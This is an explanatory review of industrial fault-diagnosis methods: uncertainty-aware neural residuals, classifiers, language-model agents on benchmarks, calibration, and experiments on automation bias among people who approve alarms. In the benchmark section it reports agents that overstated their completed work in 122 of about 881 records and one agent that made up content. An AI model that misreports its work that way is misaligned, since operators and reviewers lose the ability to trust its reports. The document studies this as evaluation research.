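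A residual is the difference between a sensor reading and the value a model predicts from other signals. Suppose a pump fills an upper water tank, which drains into a lower one. A model can predict the lower tank's level from the flows in and out. If the measured level differs from the prediction, there may be a leak, a blockage or a bad sensor in that part of the system.

To locate a fault, engineers build several residuals that each cover a different part of the system. When a residual raises an alarm, the software rules out every explanation that would not affect that residual, including the explanation that nothing is wrong. It rules out nothing when a residual raises no alarm, because a small fault may not trigger one. False alarms are especially harmful because they can eliminate the correct diagnosis and leave only wrong ones.

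Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, tried to reduce false alarms by measuring how uncertain each prediction was. They trained a group of neural networks on healthy data for each residual. Network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the software calculates two quantities:

- noise = the average of the σₘ²
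- unfamiliarity = the average of (μₘ − μ)², where μ is the average of all the means

The networks tend to agree in conditions like those in the training data and to diverge elsewhere, so a wide spread between their means suggests that conditions are new. The software adds the two quantities to get a total variance σ², and then applies three rules:

1. If unfamiliarity exceeds a limit taken from the training data, the result is "out of range", whatever the size of the residual.
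2. Otherwise, if the residual is larger than 2.58σ, the result is a fault.
3. Otherwise there is no conclusion.

An alarm threshold of 2.58σ gives a 1% false alarm rate for each residual if errors are normally distributed. The threshold rises in noisy conditions because σ increases.

In a simulated two-tank system, an uncertainty measure based on disagreement among networks suppressed many false alarms but failed for a partial blockage after the lower tank. One residual kept raising alarms even though it should not have responded to that fault. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, its network had learned statistical correlations between the signals instead of the true dynamics. The uncertainty measure did not screen these alarms out, presumably because all the networks had learned similar correlations from the same data and made the same wrong prediction. If alarms with low uncertainty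 had skipped review, these would have reached a crew and could have directed it to the wrong part of the system. The proposed remedy is to also train each residual on data recorded during faults elsewhere in the system, so that it does not respond to them.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to match features of sensor data to faults by training on examples with known answers. Engineers split the sensor records into time windows and calculate features such as averages and trends for each one. For the simulated refrigerator, Narisetty and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 300 labelled windows. It identified 98.5% of the test cases correctly. In a separate stress test, halving the window length reduced its F1 score from 1.00 to 0.65, so a more reliable diagnosis may require waiting for more data.

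The classifiers in the same study needed roughly 120 to 300 labelled examples to reach 99% accuracy, and few owners have 300 well-documented faults. With six examples, the classifiers were right only 16% to 42% of the time.

A classifier may also be good at identifying a fault's type but poor at locating it, so a crew might bring the right equipment to the wrong section of line. Idaho National Laboratory, on its grid fault detection page (updated February 2026), considers machine learning promising for distinguishing fault types by their waveforms, but expects it to help less with location unless the grid has more precise, time-stamped measurements.

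### Language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose the steps of an investigation. It reads a question or an alarm, then repeatedly calls tools that return sensor data or maintenance records and reads the results until it writes a diagnosis. Unlike a classifier, it can use text that people have not labeled.

Narisetty and colleagues built an agent that calls the model Claude Opus 4.8 five times, to flag an anomaly, name the fault, propose an action, veto unsafe actions and give a final verdict. Without examples, the agent detected faults about as well as the random forest but named the right condition in only 68.5% of cases. It recognised none of the 29 helium leaks and called 23 of them blockages.

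The agent's errors were concentrated in particular faults. It correctly diagnosed all 36 sudden losses of superconductivity in the magnet and gave that diagnosis in no other case. The published scores imply that only 23 of its 46 blockage diagnoses were correct. On this simulator, an operator could reasonably accept the magnet diagnosis without review but have a person check every blockage diagnosis.

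Putting six labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 99.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a different company, improved from 71.5% to 99.5%. These figures are optimistic because Narisetty and colleagues settled on the method when they already knew which faults the agent had confused in the evaluation cases. Without the examples, the two models confused the same pairs of faults, so a second model would probably have been a poor check on the first. Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer did not help by itself either, giving 48.3% accuracy instead of 50.0% on another set of 60 cases.

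Löwenmark and colleagues tested an agent on real data from a paper machine. For each component, the agent received one day's vibration recordings at a time, along with the five most similar recordings from other components and analysts' notes on them. It then either raised an alarm or requested the next day's data. The data began 50 days before an analyst's note about the component, and a second language model judged whether the agent's report agreed with that note.

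The second model accepted 92 of 130 reports, or 71%, including 20 that were only partly right because they hedged between faults. Löwenmark and colleagues also give a figure of 65%, which matches the result of excluding those 20. Counting them as wrong gives 55%. Reports were right 75% of the time when the agent chose to stop and 67% when it had run out of data and had to answer. (The two groups add up to 140 instead of 130, so these two percentages are approximate.) The agent's choice to stop was therefore only a weak sign that its report was right.

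To test for false alarms, Löwenmark and colleagues gave the agent data from 20 cases just after a replacement. The agent raised one false alarm. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

### Benchmark scores for agents

The benchmark *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares agents on 141 tasks about chillers and air handling units in data centres. The tasks cover sensor queries, failure modes, forecasting and work orders, so diagnosis is only part of the score. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, completed 65%, and no model in the original comparison exceeded 70%. GPT-4.1 completed only 38% when it had to plan all its steps in advance.

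Results varied much more between types of equipment than between the leading models. In additional tests, agents completed nearly all of 42 tasks from a system in production use but only 26.7% of 15 tasks on compressor faults in metro trains, so an average over both would be a poor guide to their performance on compressors.

Patel and colleagues also examined about 881 records of agents at work and found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. Such errors are dangerous when nobody reviews the output, because the report looks finished. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) includes a sample scorecard for one competing agent, which retrieved the correct data in seven of the eleven tasks and made up content in two.

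The benchmark has since grown to 467 tasks. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining sources or tracing how equipment connects. Better-organised records might therefore prevent some of these failures without a better model.

In *PHMForge*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 99 tasks involving engines, bearings, motors, gearboxes and batteries. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. Both fell below the threshold of roughly 85% that Li and colleagues cite for unsupervised operation. Most failures came from using suitable tools in the wrong order or stopping too early. In one comparison, agents scored 21.3 percentage points lower when they had to find the relevant data themselves.

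| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 141 data-centre tasks | GPT-4.1 | 65% |
| Li and colleagues, 99 machine and battery tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 99 machine and battery tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, 200 simulated refrigerator cases | Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5%, or 99.0% with six examples |
| Narisetty and colleagues, 200 simulated refrigerator cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.5%, or 99.5% with six examples |

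The rows are not comparable because the tasks differ. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. However, a stronger language model is not always the best diagnostic tool. In *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a new agent beat the strongest competing method by 7.5% on one test and by more than 12% on a real customer's data. But two older agents did worse on the first test than models built specifically for sensor data.

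### Calibration

Even an accurate benchmark score doesn't show which individual answers to trust. For that, the software's stated confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. Of all diagnoses with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

P(diagnosis correct | stated confidence = c) = c

To test this, an operator groups past diagnoses by stated confidence, establishes what was actually wrong in each case, and compares the share of correct diagnoses in each group with the stated confidence. The groups have to be fairly large. If 18 of 20 diagnoses in the 90% group were correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the true share could be below the 76% threshold from the excavation example. If 45 of 50 were correct, the interval runs from 78% to 97%, which is entirely above the threshold.

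The number of verified diagnoses required rises quickly with the seriousness of a mistake. For the shutdown with the 99% threshold, the operator needs about 370 without an error. Few plants have that many faults of one kind, so test results alone will seldom justify removing the check before such a shutdown.

Good calibration isn't sufficient, because calibrated software may still be unable to tell true alarms from false ones. The detector in the first worked example would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every alarm a confidence of 8.7%. An average can also hide poor accuracy in one group. Diagnoses given 90% confidence could be right 90% of the time overall even if four fifths of them concerned familiar pumps and were right 97.5% of the time, while the remaining fifth concerned a new model and were right only 60% of the time.

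The agent benchmarks do not measure calibration. Patel and colleagues score completion, data retrieval and verification of results, while Li and colleagues score correctness and whether an agent succeeds in all three runs of a task. Repeated success is useful, but the helium leaks suggest that a model can repeat the same error.

### Declining to answer

Software can abstain and pass a case to a person instead of giving a low-confidence diagnosis. The "out of range" result in Mohammadi and colleagues' method is one form of abstention. The table compares a fixed alarm threshold with the complete method, which varies the threshold and rejects unfamiliar conditions. The last two columns show how often the software failed to rule out "no fault" when a fault was present.

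| System | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, complete method | Missed, fixed threshold | Missed, complete method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated water tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14% | 17% |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 15.0% | 3.7% | 37% | 51% |
| Petrol engine | 2.5% | 0.5% | 35% | 38% |

These percentages refer to individual samples, so a fault missed in one sample may still be detected in the next. Even so, all three systems produced fewer false alarms but missed more faults. Mohammadi and colleagues' combined measure of detection error improved in each system, but whether an owner should accept the trade-off depends on how serious the consequences of a missed fault are.

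Nearly all the reduction in false alarms on healthy equipment came from the variable threshold. In the water tanks, the false alarm rate was 1.2% with or without the rejection of unfamiliar conditions. Rejection mainly stopped residuals from reacting to faults they should not respond to, cutting such alarms from 9.1% to 2.2%. This could keep crews from looking in the wrong place, but the same residuals then missed 44% of the samples they should have detected, up from 23%.

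A real fault also creates unfamiliar conditions. In the truck, a blockage that one residual should have detected produced a mixture of alarms and "out of range" results. Mohammadi and colleagues count the "out of range" results as no alarm. If a control room sent these results to an analyst instead of discarding them, it would catch some of the missed faults, but the analyst's queue would be longer.

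The software can miss an unfamiliar condition if the change is in a signal that had little influence during training, because such a change may not make the networks disagree. A separate detector that learns the normal range of all the input signals avoids this weakness. It gave slightly lower detection error in the tanks and the truck but did worse on the engine, possibly because such detectors become less reliable when there are many signals.

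Agent benchmarks rarely test abstention. One of Patel and colleagues' tasks is to forecast a chiller's energy use when the chiller has been switched off all week, and the correct response is that the data are insufficient. But Li and colleagues revised or removed any task that an expert could not solve with the available tools, so their benchmark gives little indication of whether an agent would recognise when it lacks the means to diagnose a fault.

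### A confidence gate on a simulated refrigerator

A confidence gate lets an alarm through only if the software's confidence is high enough. Narisetty and colleagues tested one in a simulated 24-hour run in which a helium leak began after about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the readings every 30 minutes and rated its confidence as low, medium or high.

| Alarms let through | False alarms before the leak | Delay from leak to first true alarm |
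|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 29.5 minutes |
| Medium and high confidence | 6 | 29.5 minutes |
| High confidence only | 1 | 59.5 minutes |

The first scheduled reading after the leak began came 29.5 minutes later, so no setting could have detected it sooner. Requiring medium confidence removed five false alarms without delaying detection. Requiring high confidence removed another five but let the leak run for an extra half hour.

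The agent looked back over four hours of data each time, which implies about 17 readings before the leak. It raised a false alarm at 11 of them without gating and at one with the strictest gate. If leaks are rare, the strictest gate is probably worth the extra half-hour delay, because false alarms recur on every healthy day and the delay matters only when there is a leak. For a fault that does serious damage within minutes, checking every 30 minutes would be too slow with any gate.

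Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, raised no false alarms before the fault in nine runs, which covered three faults with three patterns of random noise each, so a gate would have had nothing to remove. It detected the fault at the first opportunity in eight runs and at the second in the other. Narisetty and colleagues point out that comparing nine Gemini runs with a single Claude run is not fair, so the difference may come partly from the noise in the Claude run. Still, an operator who changes models should not assume that the old gate setting will suit the new one.

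There is less evidence from real refrigerators. Narisetty and colleagues had no labelled faults from real hardware. They trained a simpler statistical detector, without a language model, on healthy data from a real refrigerator, and it raised false alarms on 6.4% of 188 further healthy windows. At 48 windows a day, that would be about three false alarms daily. The detector caught every fault in a test on real recordings, but those faults were simulated and added afterwards.

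### Why field performance is usually worse

Simulated faults are often too easy to recognise. In the refrigerator simulator, a helium leak could raise one pressure reading by 300%, compared with normal noise of 0.6%. Narisetty and colleagues also trained a classifier that perfectly distinguished simulated data from real data. The 99% scores therefore apply to the simulator, and scores on a real refrigerator could be much lower.

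Li and colleagues used public datasets, many from real machines, but derived some of the correct answers from algorithms that the agents could call as tools. An agent could therefore score well by running the expected algorithm, even where that algorithm would give the wrong result for a real machine.

The mix of faulty and healthy cases can distort a score just as much. Of the 200 refrigerator cases, 165 contained a fault. If a detector caught every fault and raised false alarms on 6.4% of healthy windows, 98.7% of its alarms would be correct on that test set, but only 1.5% would be correct if one window in 1,000 contained a fault.

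An algorithm's test score also depends on the mixture of faults in the test. In *Assessing Diagnosis Algorithms*, Pill and de Kleer imagine a system with four components, one of which causes 88.9% of failures. If a test includes equal numbers of all four faults, an algorithm that correctly diagnoses only the three rare ones scores 75%, but in use it would be right 11.1% of the time. An algorithm that recognises only the common fault would score 25% on the same test and be right 88.9% of the time in use.

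Some faults produce the same readings, so scoring software against a single "correct" answer can be misleading. Pill and de Kleer propose scoring algorithms by the costs they cause. Suppose the software gives three components a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being faulty, and a technician replaces them in that order until the symptoms stop. The technician always replaces the first, replaces the second 40% of the time and the third 10% of the time, for an average of 1.5 replacements. This average is close to what a maintenance manager wants to know, and it gives the software credit for ranking the likely causes well even when its first choice is wrong.

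Diagnostic software can also be less accurate on new equipment. Löwenmark and colleagues tested a simple method that chose among five categories by taking a vote among the notes attached to similar recordings. It was right in 82% of cases when the recordings could come from the same component, and in 36% when they had to come from others. The first figure overstates the method's accuracy because the matches could include recordings with the same note that the software had to predict. The second is a better guide to how the method would perform on a newly installed machine. Changes to existing systems can also reduce accuracy. Idaho National Laboratory warns that software may need retraining after generators are added to part of a grid that had none.

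Fault labels depend on where people looked. Patel and colleagues found that only 1 of 135 public industrial datasets included work orders or other operational context. On the paper machine, all 130 cases came from analysts' notes, so faults that everyone overlooked could not count against the agent. Some notes were also poor evidence of a fault. An experienced analyst reviewed ten cases and found that two counted as errors concerned scheduled maintenance. In both, the analyst agreed with the agent's assessment that the signals showed nothing serious.

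A field trial can avoid most of these problems if the software has no control over the equipment and people investigate a random sample of all its results, including the cases it classified as healthy. Narisetty and colleagues propose replaying 5 to 10 documented real episodes of each fault, then running this kind of live monitoring for months. The replay would be a large improvement on simulated faults, but it could not by itself justify skipping review. Even if the software diagnosed all ten episodes of a fault correctly, its true accuracy for that fault could be as low as 69%.

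## Experiments on people who check alarms and diagnoses

When tests cannot show that software is accurate enough to act alone, its owner can require a person to approve each diagnosis. This works only if the person rejects the wrong diagnoses without rejecting many of the right ones. Psychologists in Berlin measured how well people do this in experiments in which students ran simulated plants. Other researchers have since tested how people use AI advice in fields such as pathology.

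### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated life-support plant

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. A master alarm then comes on, and the participant must identify the fault and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the participant ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stays on.

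An automated aid can propose a diagnosis along with the alarm. The participant can check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough for most faults. For the hardest ones, the participant must also operate a control and see how the system responds. Two routine tasks compete for attention throughout: recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears.

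Manzey and colleagues used this simulation in two experiments published in 2012. In the first, 56 engineering students spent a day learning to diagnose the faults unaided and then worked in four groups of 14. One group never had an aid. The other three each had one of the aids described earlier. One aid gave a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed. The researchers told these participants that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Over two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

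Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 (43%) ordered the repair for the wrong diagnosis. Only 1 of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault was fairly easy to identify and the wrong advice must have caused most of the errors. Psychologists call this automation bias: basing a decision on an automated recommendation instead of thoroughly analyzing the available information.

Commission errors were about equally common with all three aids (6, 7 and 5 out of 14). A real difference could go undetected in groups this small, but these results don't suggest that people check a diagnosis better when they have to carry out the repair themselves.

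Even so, the aids prevented more errors than they caused. When the advice was correct, participants ordered the right repair almost every time, while the group without an aid did so about 91% of the time. Over all 19 faults, that comes to roughly 0.4 wrong repairs per person with an aid and 1.7 without. Checking was also quick, with participants who had an aid taking 21 to 29 seconds on average from alarm to correct repair order.

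The participants accepted more than two fifths of the wrong diagnoses, but a simple approval rate would have given little warning of this. They accepted about 97% of all diagnoses from an aid that was right 95% of the time. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a language-model assistant for industrial tasks, lists several definitions of excessive reliance. By one, people rely too much on advice if they accept it more often than it is right, and these participants did so only slightly. By another, people rely too much if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, and these participants did not come close to that. Neither comparison shows how many wrong diagnoses were accepted, so an operator has to count those approvals separately.

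In the last 40 minutes, everyone worked without an aid. The participants who had used one diagnosed faults as well as before. But the group whose aid had carried out the repairs kept oxygen within limits slightly less well than at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved with practice. Losing skill in controlling the plant seems to be a separate problem from losing skill in diagnosis, though two hours with an aid is too short to show what would happen over years.

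### How people approve a wrong diagnosis

Failure to check explains only 7 of the 18 cases in which participants followed the wrong diagnosis. The other 11 participants had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

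The second experiment was a way to find out what such people had seen. It had 88 participants, all with the aid that carried out repairs after confirmation. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the participant had opened and what they had shown. Eleven participants had accepted the diagnosis:

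- Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Psychologists call this kind of insufficient checking complacency.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow was actually much lower.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

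Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 had similar gaps in their memory. Eleven errors are too few to estimate how common each cause is, but the timing data from the first experiment also suggest that many people look at the evidence without taking it in.

A sign-off screen could keep the approve button inactive until the operator has opened the relevant readings. This would stop operators from skipping readings, but they could still open them without paying attention. A log showing that an operator opened the readings is therefore weak evidence that the operator evaluated them.

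People also check less thoroughly when checking takes more work. In the first experiment, participants completed about 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 91% when they also had to operate a control. The group with the most automated aid was the most likely to skip the control step. In a real plant, operating a valve to test a diagnosis takes more effort than a mouse click and may carry some risk, so operators might skip it more often than the students did.

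### What people learn from seeing the aid fail

Half of the participants in the second experiment saw the aid give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final one, and the number made no significant difference.

Participants who had seen the early failure said they trusted the aid less. Even as their trust slowly recovered, they kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the other group. People seem able to regain confidence in a tool without becoming careless again, at least within one afternoon.

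The type of failure matters, however. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned all 24 participants that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it fail to report two out of ten faults. In the main session, the aid again failed to report a fault. Of those who had only been warned, 80% did not notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen such failures in training. At the next unreported fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned more from one such failure than from the warning.

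At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the participants followed it. The two groups did about equally badly. By then the aid had failed to report two faults for every participant, so they had good reason to doubt it. They had apparently learned to watch the plant when the aid reported no fault, but not to question its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. People who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully but did not watch the plant more closely between alarms. Training would therefore need to include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

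| AutoCAMS experiment | Participants | Chose the wrong repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, first experiment, no aid | 14 | 7% |
| 2012, first experiment, aid's first error | 42 | 43% |
| 2012, second experiment, aid's first error | 44 | 20% |
| 2012, second experiment, aid's second wrong diagnosis | 44 | 5% |
| 2008, after the aid had missed two faults | 23 | 74% |

The lowest rate in the earlier AutoCAMS studies that Manzey and colleagues review was 21%, and the highest was the one from 2008. Rates on this single simulator vary too widely to assume a standard error rate for human reviewers. With the invented costs used earlier, even odds, and 2,000 of damage during the check, sign-off is worthwhile if the reviewer approves every correct diagnosis and fewer than 65% of the wrong ones. All the aided groups in the table except the last would meet that standard.

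Reviewers who work with good software may go for months without seeing it fail. Their employer could plant wrong diagnoses in a training simulator, or in live work with a safeguard that prevents anyone from acting on them. This would give reviewers the experience that helped in the second experiment and measure how many errors they approve. A rough estimate takes a fair number of cases. If reviewers approved 4 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

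### Alarms that people cannot check

Many alarms only signal that something is wrong, and the operator has no other data to check them against. In 2014, Manzey and colleagues published four experiments on such alarms, with a total of 256 participants. The participants inspected containers of product in a simulated chemical plant while ordering supplies, which involved mental arithmetic. About six containers arrived each minute, and a red light indicated that a container was probably faulty. The participant had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it pass.

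For every participant, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of sound ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between the five groups, from 5% to 81%, which gave the alarm predictive values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Participants practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the alarm was right.

The 56 students in the first experiment could not check an alarm. By the second half of the session, those whose alarms were right 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them, and those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time acted on nearly all of them. But individuals differed widely from these averages. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, a response to frequent false alarms known as the cry-wolf effect. Another 16 acted on only some alarms,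 and the remaining 3 acted on nearly all.

The mixed behaviour resembles probability matching, in which people act on alarms about as often as the alarms are right. The students acted somewhat more often than that. At a predictive value of 0.3, for example, they acted on 47% of alarms. Neither approach makes sense when people have no way to tell true alarms from false ones. At 0.3, ignoring every alarm gives the right decision 70% of the time, while acting on a random 30% of alarms gives 58% and acting on 47% gives 51%.

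Ignoring all the alarms was the best choice in this experiment because participants lost as many points for a missed fault as for a false alarm. With the costs in the water example, where a missed leak costs five times as much as a needless excavation, ignoring an alarm with a predictive value of 0.3 would cost 12,000 on average, and acting on it would cost 5,600. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be sensible in one plant and very expensive in another. For plants where misses are costly and no check is possible, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots follow such a rule for collision warnings.

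Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), analysed what appear to be the same 56 participants. How often people acted on alarms correlated more strongly with how reliable they believed the alarms to be (0.65) than with how much they said they trusted them (0.35). Trust did not explain the link between perceived reliability and behaviour. People estimated reliability fairly well, but their estimates were too high when the actual reliability was 0.1 and too low when it was 0.7 or 0.9. Telling operators how often their alarms are right might therefore influence them more than trying to build their trust.

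### Alarms that people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not order supplies. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every predictive value up to 0.7. Only 2 of the 32 students who worked with predictive values of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored more than half of their alarms in the second half of the session. Students acted directly on most alarms only at 0.9.

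As a result, people made better decisions with less accurate alarms. The students at 0.1 made the right decision on 98% of alarms and those at 0.3 on 95%, but those at 0.7 were right on only 82% because they acted on more alarms without checking. Those at 0.9 were right on 87%, slightly less than the 90% they would have reached by acting on every alarm. A fairly accurate alarm can apparently discourage people from making a check that would still be useful.

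The students also checked too much when the alarms were poor. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two. At a predictive value of 0.1, ignoring an alarm earned 1.6 points on average and checking it earned 2, a gain of 0.4, but in eight seconds a student could earn roughly 1.1 points by ordering supplies. Checking was the better use of time at 0.5, where it gained 2 points, and made little difference at 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.1 and 0.9, ordering supplies earned more. Students at 0.1 still checked most alarms rather than accept a 10% risk of missing a fault, while those at 0.9 checked far fewer and accepted a 10% risk of acting needlessly.

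This caution would be right in most real plants, where a missed fault is usually worse than a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses seem more serious than the points did. Another explanation they mention is that people may find an error more acceptable if they made it by following a machine than by ignoring one.

A third experiment, with 60 students, nearly doubled the time for a check to about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less overall, but the pattern stayed the same. A fourth experiment, also with 60 students, kept the shorter check and added another task, which changed behaviour much more. Students now ignored most alarms at a predictive value of 0.1 and acted on most without checking at 0.7. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5. Bartolucci and Vivo's model of a busy reviewer predicts a similar decline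 in checking. These results suggest that relieving control-room operators of other duties during an upset may increase checking more than making each check faster.

### High stakes and silent alarms

The way an employer describes a task can also affect how much people check. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), showed 72 students blurry images for one second and asked whether they contained the digit 3. An automated cue also gave an answer, and students could give up two points to see the image again for three seconds. They gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. The researchers told half of the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

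Students who thought they were screening for cancer looked again more often, although the points were the same. The difference was clear only with a cue that tended to raise false alarms, and the description had little effect when misses were as common as false alarms or more common. Wiczorek and Meyer had not predicted this and cannot fully explain it, so the result is weak support for using warnings about danger to improve checking.

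In both versions, students looked again more often after the cue indicated no target than after it indicated one. The 2014 experiments also suggest that people worry about misses. Students almost never checked the green lights when 98% of them were right. When 93% were right, they checked about 40% of them, but only about 9% when they also had the extra task. A busy operator is therefore unlikely to notice a fault the software missed.

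### Designs for the sign-off screen

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways designers have tried to make people less likely to accept wrong advice. They can make people consider the evidence for themselves, or help them understand the software by explaining its answer or stating how certain it is.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which written explanations supporting the AI's answer made people rely on it too much, because they tended to believe a plausible text without examining its logic or accuracy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites studies that link both more elaborate explanations and harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. This is a particular concern with language-model agents, which can explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing explanations only when a person's trust is low, because the greater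 risk then is that the person will reject good advice.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser. Having the software ask the user questions worked best, leading people to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. Visual explanations brought only a small improvement, which could have been due to chance. Displaying the AI's confidence seemed to help people judge when to follow its advice, but displaying its past performance probably made them rely on it more even when it was wrong. A good average record is useful for deciding whether to require sign-off at all, but showing it to reviewers may just encourage them to approve.

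The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. Many approval screens probably also make disagreeing more work, with one click to approve and a form to fill in to reject. A designer could require the same short entry for both, such as the reading that best supports the decision.

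Graded alarms convey confidence more simply. They have three or more levels instead of a plain yes or no. Each level indicates a different likelihood that the problem is real (Balaud and Manzey, 2015). Graded alarms are meant to help operators who face frequent false alarms. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey describe how these operators either ignore alarms, which is unsafe, or check every one, which leaves less time for other work.

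Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) report that people in earlier experiments were better at telling true alarms from false ones with three-level alarms than with sensitive yes-or-no alarms, and that they responded differently to each level. A fourth level might improve this further, but people might also simplify the task by treating two of the levels alike. Graded alarms most clearly benefit operators who have no other data, and Manzey and colleagues recommend them for that situation. If operators can check an alarm directly, the grading mainly helps them decide which alarms to check first, which works only if the levels match how often the alarms are right.

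The reviewer could also record a diagnosis before seeing the software's. This might work because, in AutoCAMS, 13 of the 14 people without an aid correctly identified the fault that 43% of the others got wrong. If the others had first recorded diagnoses that accurate, their disagreement with the aid would usually have been obvious.

The drawbacks are extra work and more disagreements. People without an aid misdiagnosed about 9% of ordinary faults. If the aid made 18 correct diagnoses and one wrong one, a reviewer who performed like them would disagree with it about 2.5 times on average, and the aid would be wrong in only about 36% of those disagreements. The reviewer would then need a good way to decide which diagnosis is right. Diagnosing from scratch also takes longer than confirming, so this design suits expensive interventions for faults that develop slowly.

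*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order with people from the United States Military Academy and from the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice. They followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, far less often than most of the AutoCAMS groups did. Everyone who received advice had answered first, so the comparison cannot show that this order caused the low rates. In both samples, people discounted correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Where wrongly rejecting a fault is the more serious mistake, as in the water example, a design that makes reviewers more stubborn could do more harm than good.

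Researchers have also begun to test AI support in simulated control rooms. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 volunteers handled three safety incidents in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The four groups differed in whether their alarms were coloured by priority and whether their instructions came on paper, on screen or from an AI system. Volunteers with prioritised alarms and paper instructions rated their instructions slightly higher than the other groups did. Amazu and colleagues left the effect on performance to a later analysis, so the experiment does not yet show whether AI support reduces errors.

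### From students to working operators

Professionals may well check more carefully than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it, such as people judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias had experts doing tasks from their own work, and similar studies that did find a bias found a much weaker one. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to review the advice properly.

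Expertise does not remove the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to respond to ice on the wings or tail. An automated aid helped them when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without an aid, even though the aircraft's movement contradicted the advice. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended an action. The AutoCAMS students showed no such difference, so it is unclear whether people check better when a screen shows only the diagnosis than when it also proposes the switching order or the repair.

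In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases, although AI advice improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but there were too few of them to rule out an effect. The 7% rate may be closer to that of motivated specialists than the 43% from AutoCAMS. But a specialist looking at an image has the main evidence in view, while a dispatcher may see only an alarm and a map.

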